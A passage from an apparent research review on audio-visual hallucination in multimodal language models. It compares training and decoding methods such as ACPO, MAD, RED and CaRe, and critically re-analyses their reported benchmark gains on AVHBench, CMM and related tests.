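The gain can't come only from the model calling more clips shifted. A third of THUD's timing clips are in sync, so a model that called every clip shifted and guessed the direction would score about 33%. Even if the trained model got every shifted clip right, it must have correctly judged at least about half of the unedited clips to be in sync to reach 83.1%.

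The model may also have had another shortcut. Moving a soundtrack leaves a gap at one end, and unless the researchers filled or trimmed it, the model could tell the direction of the shift from the position of the silence, without watching the video. The trained model did worse on small shifts than on large ones, but this could happen whether it was comparing sound with picture or detecting the gap, since a short gap is also harder to detect. A test with the picture removed would settle the matter, but Wen and colleagues don't report one.

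Training on timing only slightly improved the results for muted and swapped clips. The model had evidently not learned from the timing examples to check the soundtrack or suspect edits in general. This may be partly because only the timing prompt includes a question about whether anything is wrong. When Wen and colleagues added a small number of muted and swapped examples, the average across the three kinds of edit rose to 28 points above the original model's. For muted and swapped clips, they also found a better balance between detections and false alarms on unedited videos, especially for swaps, but they describe their training study for these two edits as incomplete.

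### Pairs made with noise and pairs made with swaps

Wen and colleagues' muted example pairs one clip with two different answers. Training can also pair one answer with two versions of the clip. The model then has to give the answer a higher probability with the right soundtrack than with the wrong one.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of pair in *OmniDPO*, with 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos. For the answer pairs, they had an audio model describe the soundtrack, then gave a vision-language model the video with and without this description. They treated the answer produced with the description as the better one. For the other kind, they added random noise to the sound or the picture and trained the model to give the better answer a higher probability with the clean clip than with the noisy one. The noise makes a stream less informative but does not make the two streams contradict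 each other.

Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026), in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, argue that noisy clips don't address the main problem, because a noisy soundtrack still broadly fits the picture. They swapped soundtracks instead. In one of their test clips, cows stand on a hillside while a man speaks and birds chirp. When asked what could be heard, the models they compared against described someone leading cows up a hill. Their method, audio-contrastive preference optimisation (ACPO), targets this error in two ways:

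- For a swapped clip and the prompt "Describe what you hear", the better answer describes the new soundtrack and the worse one describes the picture.
- For a caption that covers both streams, the model has to find the caption more probable with the original soundtrack than with a replacement.

The training used 5,000 videos, and GPT-5 split each caption into what was visible and what was audible. In VideoLLaMA2, the main test model, training updated only the audio adapter.

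*MoD-DPO* (Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani, 2026) added two requirements to the training objective. The model's answer should stay the same when researchers corrupt the stream the question isn't about, and change when they corrupt the stream the question is about. For a question about barking, corrupting the picture should not change the answer, but corrupting the soundtrack should. The first requirement is close to Ma and Lin's condition for a model that uses only the designated stream. Chaubey and colleagues report that a variant, MoD-DPO++, also improved results on three general benchmarks.

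Baid and colleagues trained VideoLLaMA2 separately with their own version of OmniDPO and with ACPO, which combines the swapped pairs with OmniDPO's pairs. Accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions rose from 74.0% to 78.4% with OmniDPO and to 79.9% with ACPO, so most of the gain came without contradictory clips. The swaps made more difference to free descriptions. On clips with a swapped soundtrack, CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption's wording matches a reference, rose from 13.1 to 18.9 with OmniDPO and to 30.6 with ACPO.

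Training on contradictory clips doesn't automatically help. Plain fine-tuning on captions of swapped clips left VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on the sound questions at 74.0% and lowered its accuracy on visible objects from 77.2% to 64.3%. Training only on pairs that keep the caption and change the soundtrack also made the model worse at judging what was visible. Baid and colleagues think the model learned to rely too much on the sound.

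### Better listening or fewer yeses?

A model that says yes too easily can raise its accuracy on AVHBench by demanding stronger evidence, even if its hearing is no better than before. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity:

$$d' = z(\text{share of present sounds affirmed}) - z(\text{share of absent sounds affirmed})$$

The function $z$ converts a share to a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. $d'$ rises if a model gets better at telling present sounds from absent ones, but stays roughly constant if the model just becomes less likely to say yes whether or not the sound is present, because both terms then fall.

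The published scores are enough to calculate this for AVHBench's sound questions. In the table, PA is perception accuracy and HR is hallucination resistance, both in percent. The PA and HR values in the last two rows are approximations calculated from the reported accuracy and F1.

| Training and model | PA before | PA after | HR before | HR after | $d'$ before | $d'$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
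| OmniDPO, Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.8 | 94.9 | 36.4 | 60.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| OmniDPO, MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| ACPO, VideoLLaMA2 | 88.5 | 82.8 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| ACPO, Qwen2.5-Omni | 99 | 98 | 35 | 40 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| ACPO, video-SALMONN 2 | 43 | 79 | 83 | 59 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

On the sound questions, both methods seem mainly to have made Qwen2.5-Omni less likely to say yes, rather than better at detecting sounds. Its perception accuracy is so close to 100% that its $d'$ is imprecise. The change still helps users, since OmniDPO cut the share of absent sounds that the model reported hearing from about 64% to 40%. On the picture questions, however, OmniDPO raised the model's $d'$ from about 1.4 to 2.1.

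The last row shows the opposite change. Baid and colleagues report that ACPO reduces audio hallucination in video-SALMONN 2, and the model's accuracy did rise, from 63.2% to 68.8%. But the original model had said no too often, and the scores imply that after training it affirmed far more of the sounds that were present and also falsely reported about 41% of the absent sounds, up from about 17%.

VideoLLaMA2 offers the best evidence that preference training can reduce the influence of the picture. After this training, its hallucination resistance in Leng and colleagues' benchmark rose from 64.5% to 82.0% when a silent object was in view, while its perception accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. On the audio-only clips, both scores changed by a single point. They should have changed more if the training had made the model deny more sounds in general or recognize sounds better.

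### Two questions about every clip

Ordinary fine-tuning worked much better in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, the MMA-Bench paper. The researchers gave each of 1,207 matching clips ten replacement soundtracks, which made 13,277 videos including the originals. They then used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-Omni to name what was on screen and what was on the soundtrack. To get both right on a swapped clip, the model has to attend to the wording of the question. This may be why fine-tuning succeeded here and failed with Baid and colleagues' captions, although the two experiments also used different models and trained different parts of them.

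The table shows the percentage of the model's answers to the sound question that matched the class of the clip's soundtrack. For silent clips, this means the original soundtrack, which the researchers had removed.

| Clips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 46.6 | 88.1 |
| Swapped | 25.2 | 79.8 |
| Original sound, black frames | 33.7 | 82.5 |
| Original picture, silence | 54.4 | 16.2 |

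The score on swapped clips rose by 55 points, but the score on clips with black frames, where no picture could mislead the model, rose by 49. Most of the gain therefore came from naming sounds better or from learning how the benchmark classifies them. Compared with black frames, a wrong picture lowered the score by 8.5 points before training and by 2.7 afterward. The model also named the visible object's usual sound far less often on silent clips, which suggests that the picture had less influence.

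The retrained model improved on AVHBench's sound questions (from 71.7% to 79.9%) and its picture questions (from 80.7% to 85.3%). Its score on the matching task, which tests whether a model can tell if sound and picture belong together, stayed at 49.57%, so the gains can't have come from learning to detect mismatches.

### A complete grid of sounds and images

Ma and Lin designed their training so that suspicion earns nothing. They took two samples with different answers to the same question, each consisting of an image and a sound clip, and combined both images with both sounds. For the question "Is there a cello sound?", the right answers might be as follows:

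| | Cello sound | Trumpet sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cello image | Yes | No |
| Trumpet image | Yes | No |

Each answer is right for one matched and one mismatched combination, so it can be predicted only from the sound, not from the image or the presence of a mismatch. For questions about the image, the image determines the label instead. The training set had 6,176 combinations, and the loss pushed the right answer's score above the wrong answer's by a fixed margin.

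The same grid serves as a measuring instrument. Let $m_{is}$ be the model's log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" for image $i$ and sound $s$, with $c$ for cello and $t$ for trumpet. The effects of the sound and the image are

$$E_{\text{sound}} = \tfrac12\big[(m_{cc}-m_{ct})+(m_{tc}-m_{tt})\big] \qquad E_{\text{image}} = \tfrac12\big[(m_{cc}-m_{tc})+(m_{ct}-m_{tt})\big]$$

and the Shortcut Index is the image's share of the total:

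$$SI = \frac{|E_{\text{image}}|}{|E_{\text{sound}}|+|E_{\text{image}}|}$$

Suppose $m$ is 2 when the cello is both seen and heard, 0 when it is only seen or only heard, and −2 when it is neither. Both effects are then 2, and the index is 0.5. If the image had no effect on $m$, the index would be 0.

Ma and Lin set aside 257 of their 387 groups of questions, registered seven hypotheses with criteria for success, and ran the tests once, after training had finished. These precautions are rare in this field and make it unlikely that the researchers tuned their method to the test. All seven hypotheses met their criteria. For one, the registered text allowed a wider margin than the analysis script, but the result fell within both. The index for questions about sound fell from 0.559 to 0.224.

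The index only compares the probabilities of two fixed answers, so Ma and Lin also had the models write their own answers for 510 mismatched combinations. They also trained three versions, each without part of the method. The first used only one of the two possible swaps for each pair. The second was trained to answer "mismatch" for mismatched combinations. The third removed a stream instead of replacing it, so the two streams never conflicted. The table gives the results for LoRA training, in percent.

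| Training | Answer follows sound | Answer follows image | Unparseable | Follows sound, unparseable answers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 56.6 | 0.6 | 43.0 |
| Complete grid | 61.3 | 30.5 | 8.2 | 67.0 |
| One swap per pair | 45.1 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 55.1 |
| "Mismatch" as the answer | 33.6 | 29.9 | 36.5 | 52.8 |
| One stream removed | 43.8 | 41.6 | 14.6 | 51.1 |

Training on the complete grid with LoRA raised the share of answers that followed the sound from 42.8% to 61.3%, though nearly a third still followed the image. When Ma and Lin updated all of the language model's weights instead, the share that followed the sound rose by only 13.7 points.

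Unparseable answers, which the scoring program couldn't read as yes or no, count as failures in the first column. This is harsh on the weaker versions, because many of their unparseable answers contained a clear yes or no followed by a formatting error. When these answers are left out, the complete grid's lead over the version with one swap per pair shrinks from 16 points to 12. The complete grid also stays ahead when the text is read more leniently, so formatting errors account for only part of its lead.

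The version trained to answer "mismatch" most directly tests whether a model has learned to listen or only to suspect a conflict. It reported a mismatch in about a third of its answers, which was correct for these clips but didn't tell the user whether there was a cello sound. When it answered yes or no, it followed the sound only slightly more than half the time. Learning to notice a conflict had not taught it which stream to use. AVID-Qwen, which Chen, Wang and colleagues trained to find and explain mismatches, might have the same weakness, since their scores don't cover questions about a single stream.

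Two further results suggest that missing examples are part of the cause. In a smaller experiment, training on the matched combinations alone achieved only about a third of the reduction in the index and didn't make the model's written answers follow the sound more often. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, didn't remove the shortcut either. Ma and Lin tried six reward schemes, including some in which a second model judged the description of each stream. One of these judges approved the visual descriptions about three times as often as the audio descriptions, and training with it increased the image's influence.

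The matched combinations also serve as controls, and training did not lower the model's accuracy on them. When Ma and Lin compared the probabilities of the two answers, accuracy on matched questions about sound rose from 64.2% to 72.3%. The improvement on mismatched clips carried over to everyday sounds in another dataset, AVQA, where the share of written answers that followed the sound rose from 44.4% to 62.5%.

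On AVHBench, the model got better at detecting real sounds but slightly worse at rejecting false ones. Its accuracy on objects that make a sound rose from 49.1% to 61.7%, then to 75.4% after further reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on silent objects, calculated from the reported figures, fell from about 75% to 74% and then 71%. Sensitivity rose from about 0.6 to 0.9 and then 1.2, so the model's listening improved overall. Accuracy on the matching task rose by 7.2 points, to about 63%, even though the training included no questions about whether sound and picture matched.

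### Why the gains are hard to rank

Ma and Lin collected the gains that several papers report for Qwen2.5-Omni on AVHBench. "Before" is the score, in percent, that each paper reports for its starting model on the sound questions, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Training | Before | Change, sound questions | Change, matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACPO | 66.7 | +2.6 | not given |
| OmniDPO | 67.6 | +9.9 | not given |
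| MoD-DPO++ | 77.4 | +6.0 | +15.0 |
| MMA-Bench tuning | 71.7 | +8.2 | 0.0 |
| Complete grid | 61.9 | +5.8 | +7.2 |
| Complete grid, then reinforcement learning | 61.9 | +11.3 | +7.3 |

The model with the lowest starting score gained the most. Ma and Lin started from a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that they had already fine-tuned for reasoning, and some of their improvement may only restore what the model lost in that step. The other four papers all started from the released model, but their scores for it range from 66.7% to 77.4%, presumably because they used different prompts and settings. That spread is larger than any of the four gains. OmniDPO's training brought the model to 77.5%, almost exactly the score that Chaubey and colleagues measured before training.

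## Changing how the answer is chosen, without retraining

Several groups have tried to reduce cross-modal hallucinations without retraining the model. They run it more than once on the same clip, usually with part of the input removed, and use the differences between the runs to adjust the answer. This can work only if the model has already picked up the right information, so the experiments also test whether it has.

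### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding computes the scores (logits) of the candidates for the next word twice, once with the full input and once with one stream masked, meaning blanked out or hidden. It then adjusts each candidate's score:

$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = (1+\alpha)\,S_{\text{full}} - \alpha\,S_{\text{masked}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, with no correction at $\alpha = 0$. The right-hand side equals $S_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{masked}})$, so the formula amplifies the difference the masked stream made.

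In an invented example, a fire engine is visible but silent, and a user asks whether it is making a sound:

| Answer | Full input | Sound masked | Adjusted with $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.4 = 1.6 |
| No | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.6 = 2.4 |

With the full input, the model answers yes. The soundtrack lowers the score for yes by 0.4 and raises the score for no by 0.9, but this is not enough to outweigh the picture. Contrastive decoding doubles the soundtrack's effect, which changes the answer to no. Any $\alpha$ above about 0.38 would also change the answer.

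If the soundtrack had not affected the scores, the first two columns would be identical and no value of $\alpha$ could change the answer. The method can also miss a real contribution from the sound, because a model may compensate for missing sound by relying more on the picture, as Cascone and colleagues found.

### AVCD: masking combinations of streams

Jung, Jang and Chung (2025), in *AVCD*, extended the contrast to combinations of streams. Their method first measures how much attention the latest token pays to the text, the picture and the sound, and treats the input with the most attention as dominant. It then masks the other two, separately and together, by hiding the tokens that received the most attention. On AVHBench the dominant input was the text. In that case, with the same $\alpha$ for both streams, the combined score is

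$$S_{\text{AVCD}} = (2+2\alpha)\,S_{\text{both}} + S_{\text{sound}} + S_{\text{picture}} - 2\alpha\,S_{\text{neither}}$$

where each subscript names the streams left unmasked. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 2.5 for AVHBench, so the four weights are 7, 1, 1 and −5.

The extra runs take time, so AVCD skips them when the model is confident, which leaves confident hallucinations uncorrected. It measures confidence by the entropy of the next-word probabilities, $H = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$, which is low when one word has nearly all the probability. AVCD usually skipped the extra runs when entropy was below 0.6. With natural logarithms, a choice between yes and no falls below that threshold once either answer has more than about 71% of the probability.

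VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVHBench rose from 78.05% to 81.95%, and video-SALMONN's from 60.00% to 66.83%. Every AVHBench accuracy in the paper matches a whole number of correct answers out of 205, so the researchers probably tested on 205 questions, not the full 5,302. The gains would then be 8 and 14 more correct answers. A simpler extension of contrastive decoding, which added random noise to the inputs, lowered VideoLLaMA2's score to 62.44%.

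In *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation*, Ra, Jung and colleagues (2026) later found that models took 1.2 to 5.7 times as long to produce their first token with AVCD as without it.

### Keeping the streams apart in the early layers

*Fork-Merge Decoding* (Jung, Jang and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, runs the first few layers of the model twice, once with the picture blanked out and once with the sound blanked out. It then merges the hidden states and runs the remaining layers once on the result, without contrasting scores.

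In VideoLLaMA2, the merge comes after 5 of the 28 layers. Each picture token takes 80% of its new state from the run that had the picture and 20% from the other run. Sound tokens reverse those proportions, and the question's tokens take half from each run. Using a 50–50 mix for every token cut accuracy on AVHBench's sound questions from 77.0% to 55.4%.

In one test clip, which closely resembles the invented example, a fire truck is moving but the soundtrack contains only background chatter. VideoLLaMA2 normally answers that the truck is making a sound, but with fork-merge decoding it answers that the truck isn't.

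Such corrections were rare. Accuracy on sound questions rose from 77.03% to 77.70%, or 14 more right answers out of 2,090, and accuracy on visible objects rose by 3 answers out of 936. Video-SALMONN gained between two and three points on each of the three yes-or-no tasks. Generating a token took about half as long again as normal. (The paper labels these figures as tokens per second, but treats lower values as faster.)

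Merging sound and picture later in VideoLLaMA2 improved its answers about sound but made it worse at judging what was visible and whether the two matched. Keeping them separate through the first five layers gave only a small gain, which suggests that little of the harm arises there. This fits the results of Selvakumar and colleagues, who improved descriptions of swapped sound by blocking attention to the picture in the last layers.

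### MAD: weighting the streams by the question

AVCD's formula gives the sound-only and picture-only runs equal weight, even if the question is only about sound. The fire engine shows why this can fail. Suppose that the four runs produce the following scores, again invented:

| Input | Yes | No | Lead of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and sound | 2.0 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Picture only | 2.4 | 0.6 | +1.8 |
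| Sound only | 0.4 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Question only | 1.2 | 0.8 | +0.4 |

With AVCD's weights, "yes" leads by 7 × 0.5 + 1.8 − 1.2 − 5 × 0.4 = 2.1, so the answer stays wrong.

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, let the question determine the weights. They first ask the model "To answer this question, which modality is needed (audio, video, or both)?" and record the probabilities of the three words, $r_A$, $r_V$ and $r_{AV}$. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAD*, a later extension of the method, reduce MAD's formula to four weights:

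$$
\begin{aligned}
w_{\text{both}} &= 2 + 2\gamma r_{AV} & w_{\text{sound}} &= 1 + \gamma(r_A - r_{AV}) \\
w_{\text{picture}} &= 1 + \gamma(r_V - r_{AV}) & w_{\text{neither}} &= -\gamma(r_A + r_V)
\end{aligned}
$$

Chung and colleagues set the strength $\gamma$ to 2.5. If the model gives "audio" a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each, the weights are 2.5 for both streams together, 2.75 for sound alone, 1 for the picture alone and −2.25 for neither. The lead of "yes" over "no" falls to −1.15, so the answer changes to "no".

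On AVHBench's sound questions, MAD raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni from 73.0% to 78.7% and that of VideoLLaMA2 from 75.7% to 79.7%. The gains were larger on CMM's visual-dominance questions, where Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 64.5% to 76.8% and VideoLLaMA2 from 71.8% to 82.3%. MAD runs the model up to four times for every word, and Ra and colleagues found that the first token took 2.6 times as long as usual to appear.

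About three quarters of VideoLLaMA2's overall gain on CMM from MAD didn't depend on knowing which stream mattered to the question. When Chung and colleagues set all three probabilities to one third, the model still improved from 73.5% to 79.4%, compared with 81.3% for the full method. With equal probabilities, MAD's formula is the same as AVCD's with an $\alpha$ of 0.83, though the two methods mask the streams differently.

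The question mattered more on AVHBench, where Deng and colleagues found that equal probabilities raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on sound questions by only 0.2 points, while MAD raised it by 3.7.

### Relevant evidence decoding

Ra and colleagues use the same four kinds of run to work out how much each stream contributed. Relevant evidence decoding (RED), published in October 2026, splits the change in a word's log-probability into three parts:

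$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{sound}} &= \log p_{\text{sound}} - \log p_{\text{neither}} \\
\Delta_{\text{picture}} &= \log p_{\text{picture}} - \log p_{\text{neither}} \\
\Delta_{\text{joint}} &= \log p_{\text{both}} + \log p_{\text{neither}} - \log p_{\text{sound}} - \log p_{\text{picture}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The joint part is what remains after subtracting the separate contributions of the sound and the picture. For the fire engine, the sound changes the lead of "yes" by −1.6, the picture by +1.4 and the joint part by +0.3. These add up to the 0.1 difference between the run with both streams and the run with neither.

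The model then uses the question's text alone to classify it as needing the sound, the picture, both, a comparison of the two, or neither. RED adds only the part for that category to the ordinary score. The fire-engine question needs the sound, so the lead becomes 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1 and the answer is no. For a question about whether sound and picture match, RED adds the joint part. It computes only the runs it needs, which keeps the average wait for the first token to 1.5 times normal.

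The table gives accuracy in percent before and after.

| Model | AVHBench: making sound? | AVHBench: visible? | AVHBench: matching | CMM: visual dominance | CMM: audio dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 73.4 → 85.5 | 80.3 → 84.0 | 74.9 → 76.3 | 69.5 → 86.0 | 71.5 → 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 73.3 → 81.2 | 80.4 → 83.6 | 62.9 → 70.7 | 69.2 → 75.8 | 84.2 → 87.0 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1 | 76.5 → 82.1 | 80.4 → 78.4 | 57.8 → 65.2 | 73.5 → 83.5 | 84.0 → 88.0 |

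RED also subtracts average scores calculated from 100 questions of the same benchmark, which may make it look more effective than it is. This step doesn't use the answers to those questions, but half of the correct answers in AVHBench and CMM are yes, so it can offset a bias towards yes in a way that wouldn't work on a benchmark with a different mix. On CMM, the step added 1.9 points for the larger Qwen2.5-Omni and almost nothing for the other two models.

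Better evidence comes from a swap test on 3,359 pairs built from AVHBench. In some pairs, the researchers replaced the sound or picture the question was about, so that the right answer changed. They counted a success only if the model got both versions right, so a model that always says yes or always says no scores zero. RED raised the success rate on questions about sound from 28.0% to 58.3%. In other pairs, they replaced only the picture, which shouldn't affect an answer about sound. The answer changed in 26.3% of these pairs without RED and 9.2% with it. RED therefore made answers about sound depend more on the soundtrack and less on the picture.

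The correction did little for timing. On SVHalluc's three temporal tasks, the larger Qwen2.5-Omni averaged 44.9% with and without it.

### Correcting the choice of stream

Mi and colleagues, whose reruns showed that many wrong answers become right without the competing stream, built a correction on that finding in October 2026. Their method, CaRe, works in four steps:

1. The model reads only the question and indicates whether it needs audio, video or both.
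2. If it needs just one stream, the model answers once with both streams and once with only that one.
3. If the two answers agree, the original answer stands.
4. If they differ, the model runs again with both streams, and CaRe shifts its hidden state towards the one from the single-stream run.

The shift applies to the last token of the prompt in the last three layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h_{\text{single}} - h)$$

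Setting $\alpha = 1$ would copy the single-stream state. In the larger Qwen2.5-Omni, $\alpha$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. It is higher when the single-stream answer is more decisive, and it decreases with each layer.

On CMM's two dominance subsets, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 85.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 73.0% to 86.9% for MiniCPM-o 2.6. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the two runs gave different answers to 167 of the 800 questions, and the overall gain was about 123 more correct answers. Questions took 6.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary run alone. MAD averaged 16.6 seconds on the same questions, though a few very slow cases raised that average.

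The reported gains on AVHBench are harder to believe. On sound questions, CaRe supposedly raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by 13.3 points, from 67.6% to 80.9%. CaRe changes answers only where the original and single-stream answers disagree. The single-stream answer was right on 54.2% of those questions, so the original was right on the other 45.8%, because one of two conflicting yes-or-no answers must be right. CaRe raised accuracy on these questions to 63.1%, a gain of 17.3 points. For that to produce an overall gain of 13.3 points, the answers would have to disagree on 77% of all questions, and accuracy on the rest would have to exceed 100%.

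The starting score is therefore probably too low. It is identical to the one in the OmniDPO paper, so it may come from a different test setup. If the other figures are right, the true gain was at most about 9 points.

When the runs disagree, the combined run is sometimes the correct one. Deng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni on the same 800 CMM questions. The combined run was wrong 4.5% of the time when the sound-only and picture-only runs were both right, and right 8.7% of the time when both were wrong. Their extension of MAD, conflict-aware decoding, therefore moves weight away from the combined run only when the single-stream answers are decisive and relevant to the question. It scored 84.1% on AVHBench's two hallucination tasks, compared with 81.2% for MAD.

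### The same methods tested by different groups

Four groups tested AVCD and MAD on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. The table shows accuracy in percent on questions about sound.

| Tested by | AVHBench: no change | AVHBench: AVCD | AVHBench: MAD | CMM: no change | CMM: AVCD | CMM: MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | 73.0 | 75.8 | 78.7 | 64.5 | 66.3 | 76.8 |
| Deng and colleagues | 75.7 | 75.6 | 79.4 | 69.5 | 66.3 | 77.3 |
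| Ra and colleagues | 73.4 | 76.4 | 78.8 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 77.0 |
| Mi and colleagues | 67.6 | 77.9 | 79.0 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 69.5 |

Different groups' scores for MAD on AVHBench agree to within a point, but the gains they report range from 3.7 to 11.4 points, mainly because their starting scores differ. On CMM, three groups found that MAD raised the model's score to about 77%, while Mi and colleagues found almost no improvement, so CaRe's large lead over MAD on CMM is doubtful.

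AVCD's benefit is much less certain. It lowered the CMM score in two of the four tests and left it unchanged in a third. Deng and colleagues found that it reduced VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVHBench's two hallucination tasks from 76.6% to 73.6%, although VideoLLaMA2 was one of the models AVCD was designed on.

### What the corrections make worse

A correction that favours "no" could make a model miss some sounds that are present. The published scores don't separate matched clips from swapped ones, but perception accuracy (PA) gives some idea of this effect. PA and hallucination resistance (HR) can be calculated for CaRe on CMM from the accuracy and F1 that Mi and colleagues report. The values below are approximate percentages.

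| Model and questions | PA before | PA after | HR before | HR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, visual dominance | 96 | 95 | 43 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, audio dominance | 94 | 90 | 49 | 90 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, visual dominance | 94 | 93 | 63 | 77 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, audio dominance | 90 | 87 | 46 | 90 |

The losses on things that are present are small compared with the gains on things that are absent. Ra and colleagues report no such loss on average for RED, which raised the rate of correct "yes" answers from 78.8% to 84.7% and lowered the rate of incorrect ones from 23.6% to 19.3%.

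These corrections are riskier on questions that need both sound and picture. On SVHalluc's scene task, which compares the speech with the video, the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni scored 74.5% without any correction, 65.3% with RED and 59.2% with MAD. On a difficult set of questions about musical performances, RED raised the larger model's overall accuracy from 31.9% to 40.5%, but its accuracy at counting by ear fell from 59.7% to 47.1%. Scores on tests of general video understanding mostly changed little. CaRe changed two models' scores on Daily-Omni by half a point or less. MAD raised VideoLLaMA2's score on WorldSense by 2.3 points in its developers' test and lowered it by 0.9 points in the test by Deng and colleagues.

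### Was the right information available?

None of these methods gives the model new knowledge, so a corrected answer must draw on something the model had already computed. The swap test makes it unlikely that the gains come only from answering "no" more often. So in many of its errors, the model had detected the relevant sound or sight but failed to use it when given both audio and visual input.

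It hadn't always done so. In the swap test by Ra and colleagues, models got both versions right in 59.7% of pairs when they received only the stream they needed, compared with 44.0% when they received both streams. They therefore failed on about 40% of pairs even without the other stream to mislead them, perhaps because they misidentified the sound or picture.

The same researchers also tried withholding the stream that a question didn't need. The larger Qwen2.5-Omni scored 81.7% on AVHBench and 88.3% on CMM this way, almost the same as with RED (81.9% and 89.2%). On these benchmarks, nearly all of the benefit comes from knowing which stream to ignore, which is easy to tell because the questions end in phrases such as "in the audio" or "in the video". A simple rule that looked for such cues worked as well as asking the model. RED's advantage was larger on the difficult music questions, where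 it scored 40.5% compared with 37.0% for withholding a stream, because many of them need sound and picture together.

These results do not show where in the model the interference occurs. MAD and RED adjust the scores after the last layer, so they would work wherever the picture came to dominate. CaRe worked best in the last three layers, but a late change can also correct an error that arose earlier. The probe-guided correction in *Senses Wide Shut* does not locate the interference either.

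Most of the evidence also comes from questions with a fixed set of answers. CaRe needs such a set to detect a disagreement, and Ra and colleagues didn't test RED on long descriptions. AVCD did raise VideoLLaMA2's score for AVHBench captions from 3.14 to 3.31, and fork-merge decoding raised it from 2.84 to 2.94. But these scores are overall ratings by a language model and don't measure how many invented sounds disappeared.

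## Where the kinds of test agree, where they clash, and how far they can be trusted

The table lists the findings from each kind of test on three questions about clips whose sound and picture disagree.

| Kind of test | Does the picture override the sound more than the reverse? | Do models notice a mismatch? | Does the sound register in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about ordinary videos | Yes in the models of 2024, less clearly since | Little evidence, as most questions concern one stream | Often, since many wrong answers become right without the other stream |
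| Swapped soundtracks | In most models, but not clearly in Qwen2.5-Omni | Rarely in open descriptions, more often when the prompt asks | Partly, as models often can't name a sound even without a misleading picture |
| Muted soundtracks | No evidence, as there is no sound to override | Rarely, apart from Ming-Omni | Does not apply |
| Shifted soundtracks | No evidence | Rarely, though Gemini does better with larger shifts | Yes for speech, which some models can match to a scene |
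| Contradictory speech | No, as the speech or the text often wins | Gemini usually does when asked, most open models don't | Yes, as Qwen3-Omni transcribes most words correctly |
| Measurements inside models | Yes, in descriptions of swapped clips | Probably for false visual details, unproven for false details about sound | Yes, for many sounds |

The designs agree best on the last question. Tests that block the picture, remove it, or read words from the audio tokens all suggest that models take in more of the soundtrack than they mention in their descriptions. Cascone and colleagues used a different method and got a compatible result. The models that mentioned a heard event relied mainly on the audio to do so.

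### Which stream overrides which

The main conclusions differ on the first question. Wen and colleagues conclude that models infer sounds from the picture, while *C³PO* concludes that they rely too much on "textual or auditory priors" and neglect what is visible. Both can be right, because Wen and colleagues used accident sounds and *C³PO* relies heavily on speech, which models recognise much better.

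Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hallucination in video models, treats a conflict between sound and picture as sound overriding visible evidence. It defines a hallucination as a plausible statement that contradicts what can be observed in the video, so its categories have no obvious place for an invented sound. Yet AVHBench, which the survey lists under this kind of conflict, has about twice as many questions about invented sounds as about invented objects. The survey's table gives 83.9% as the best performance on AVHBench, but that is the score of Kim and colleagues' retrained Video-LLaMA on visible objects, and the same model scored 77.3% on sounds.

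Poor audio processing may also make the picture seem more dominant than it is. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented the same kinds of question with text, images or audio in different roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 20 points on average when audio replaced text, even though no picture conflicted with the audio. In AVI-Bench, Wang and colleagues also found that most models did better on tasks led by the picture than on those led by the sound.

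A model that recognises most pictures but only a third of sounds would be right to rely on the picture when both bear on the same fact, though not when the question is about the sound. Researchers could separate a preference for the picture from poor hearing by testing each model only on clips whose sound and picture it identifies equally well when each is presented alone. Al Nazi and colleagues balanced their material this way for people, but not for each model.

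### Why the same model looks good on one test and bad on another

Qwen3-Omni answered 77% of AVHBench's sound questions correctly. It named the sound in 57% of MMA-Bench's matched clips and 15% of its swapped ones, and it never reported silence in THUD's muted clips.

The answer format explains some of this. Guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no question but only about 2% with MMA-Bench's 49 options. A common correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random:

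$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

For Qwen3-Omni this gives

$$\frac{0.77-0.50}{0.50} = 0.54 \qquad \frac{0.574-0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.57 \qquad \frac{0.146-0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.13$$

for the yes-or-no questions, the matched clips and the swapped clips. The gap between 77% and 57% disappears, so it may be due entirely to the format. The drop on swapped clips remains. The correction is crude, because models with a yes-bias don't guess at random and the two benchmarks use different clips.

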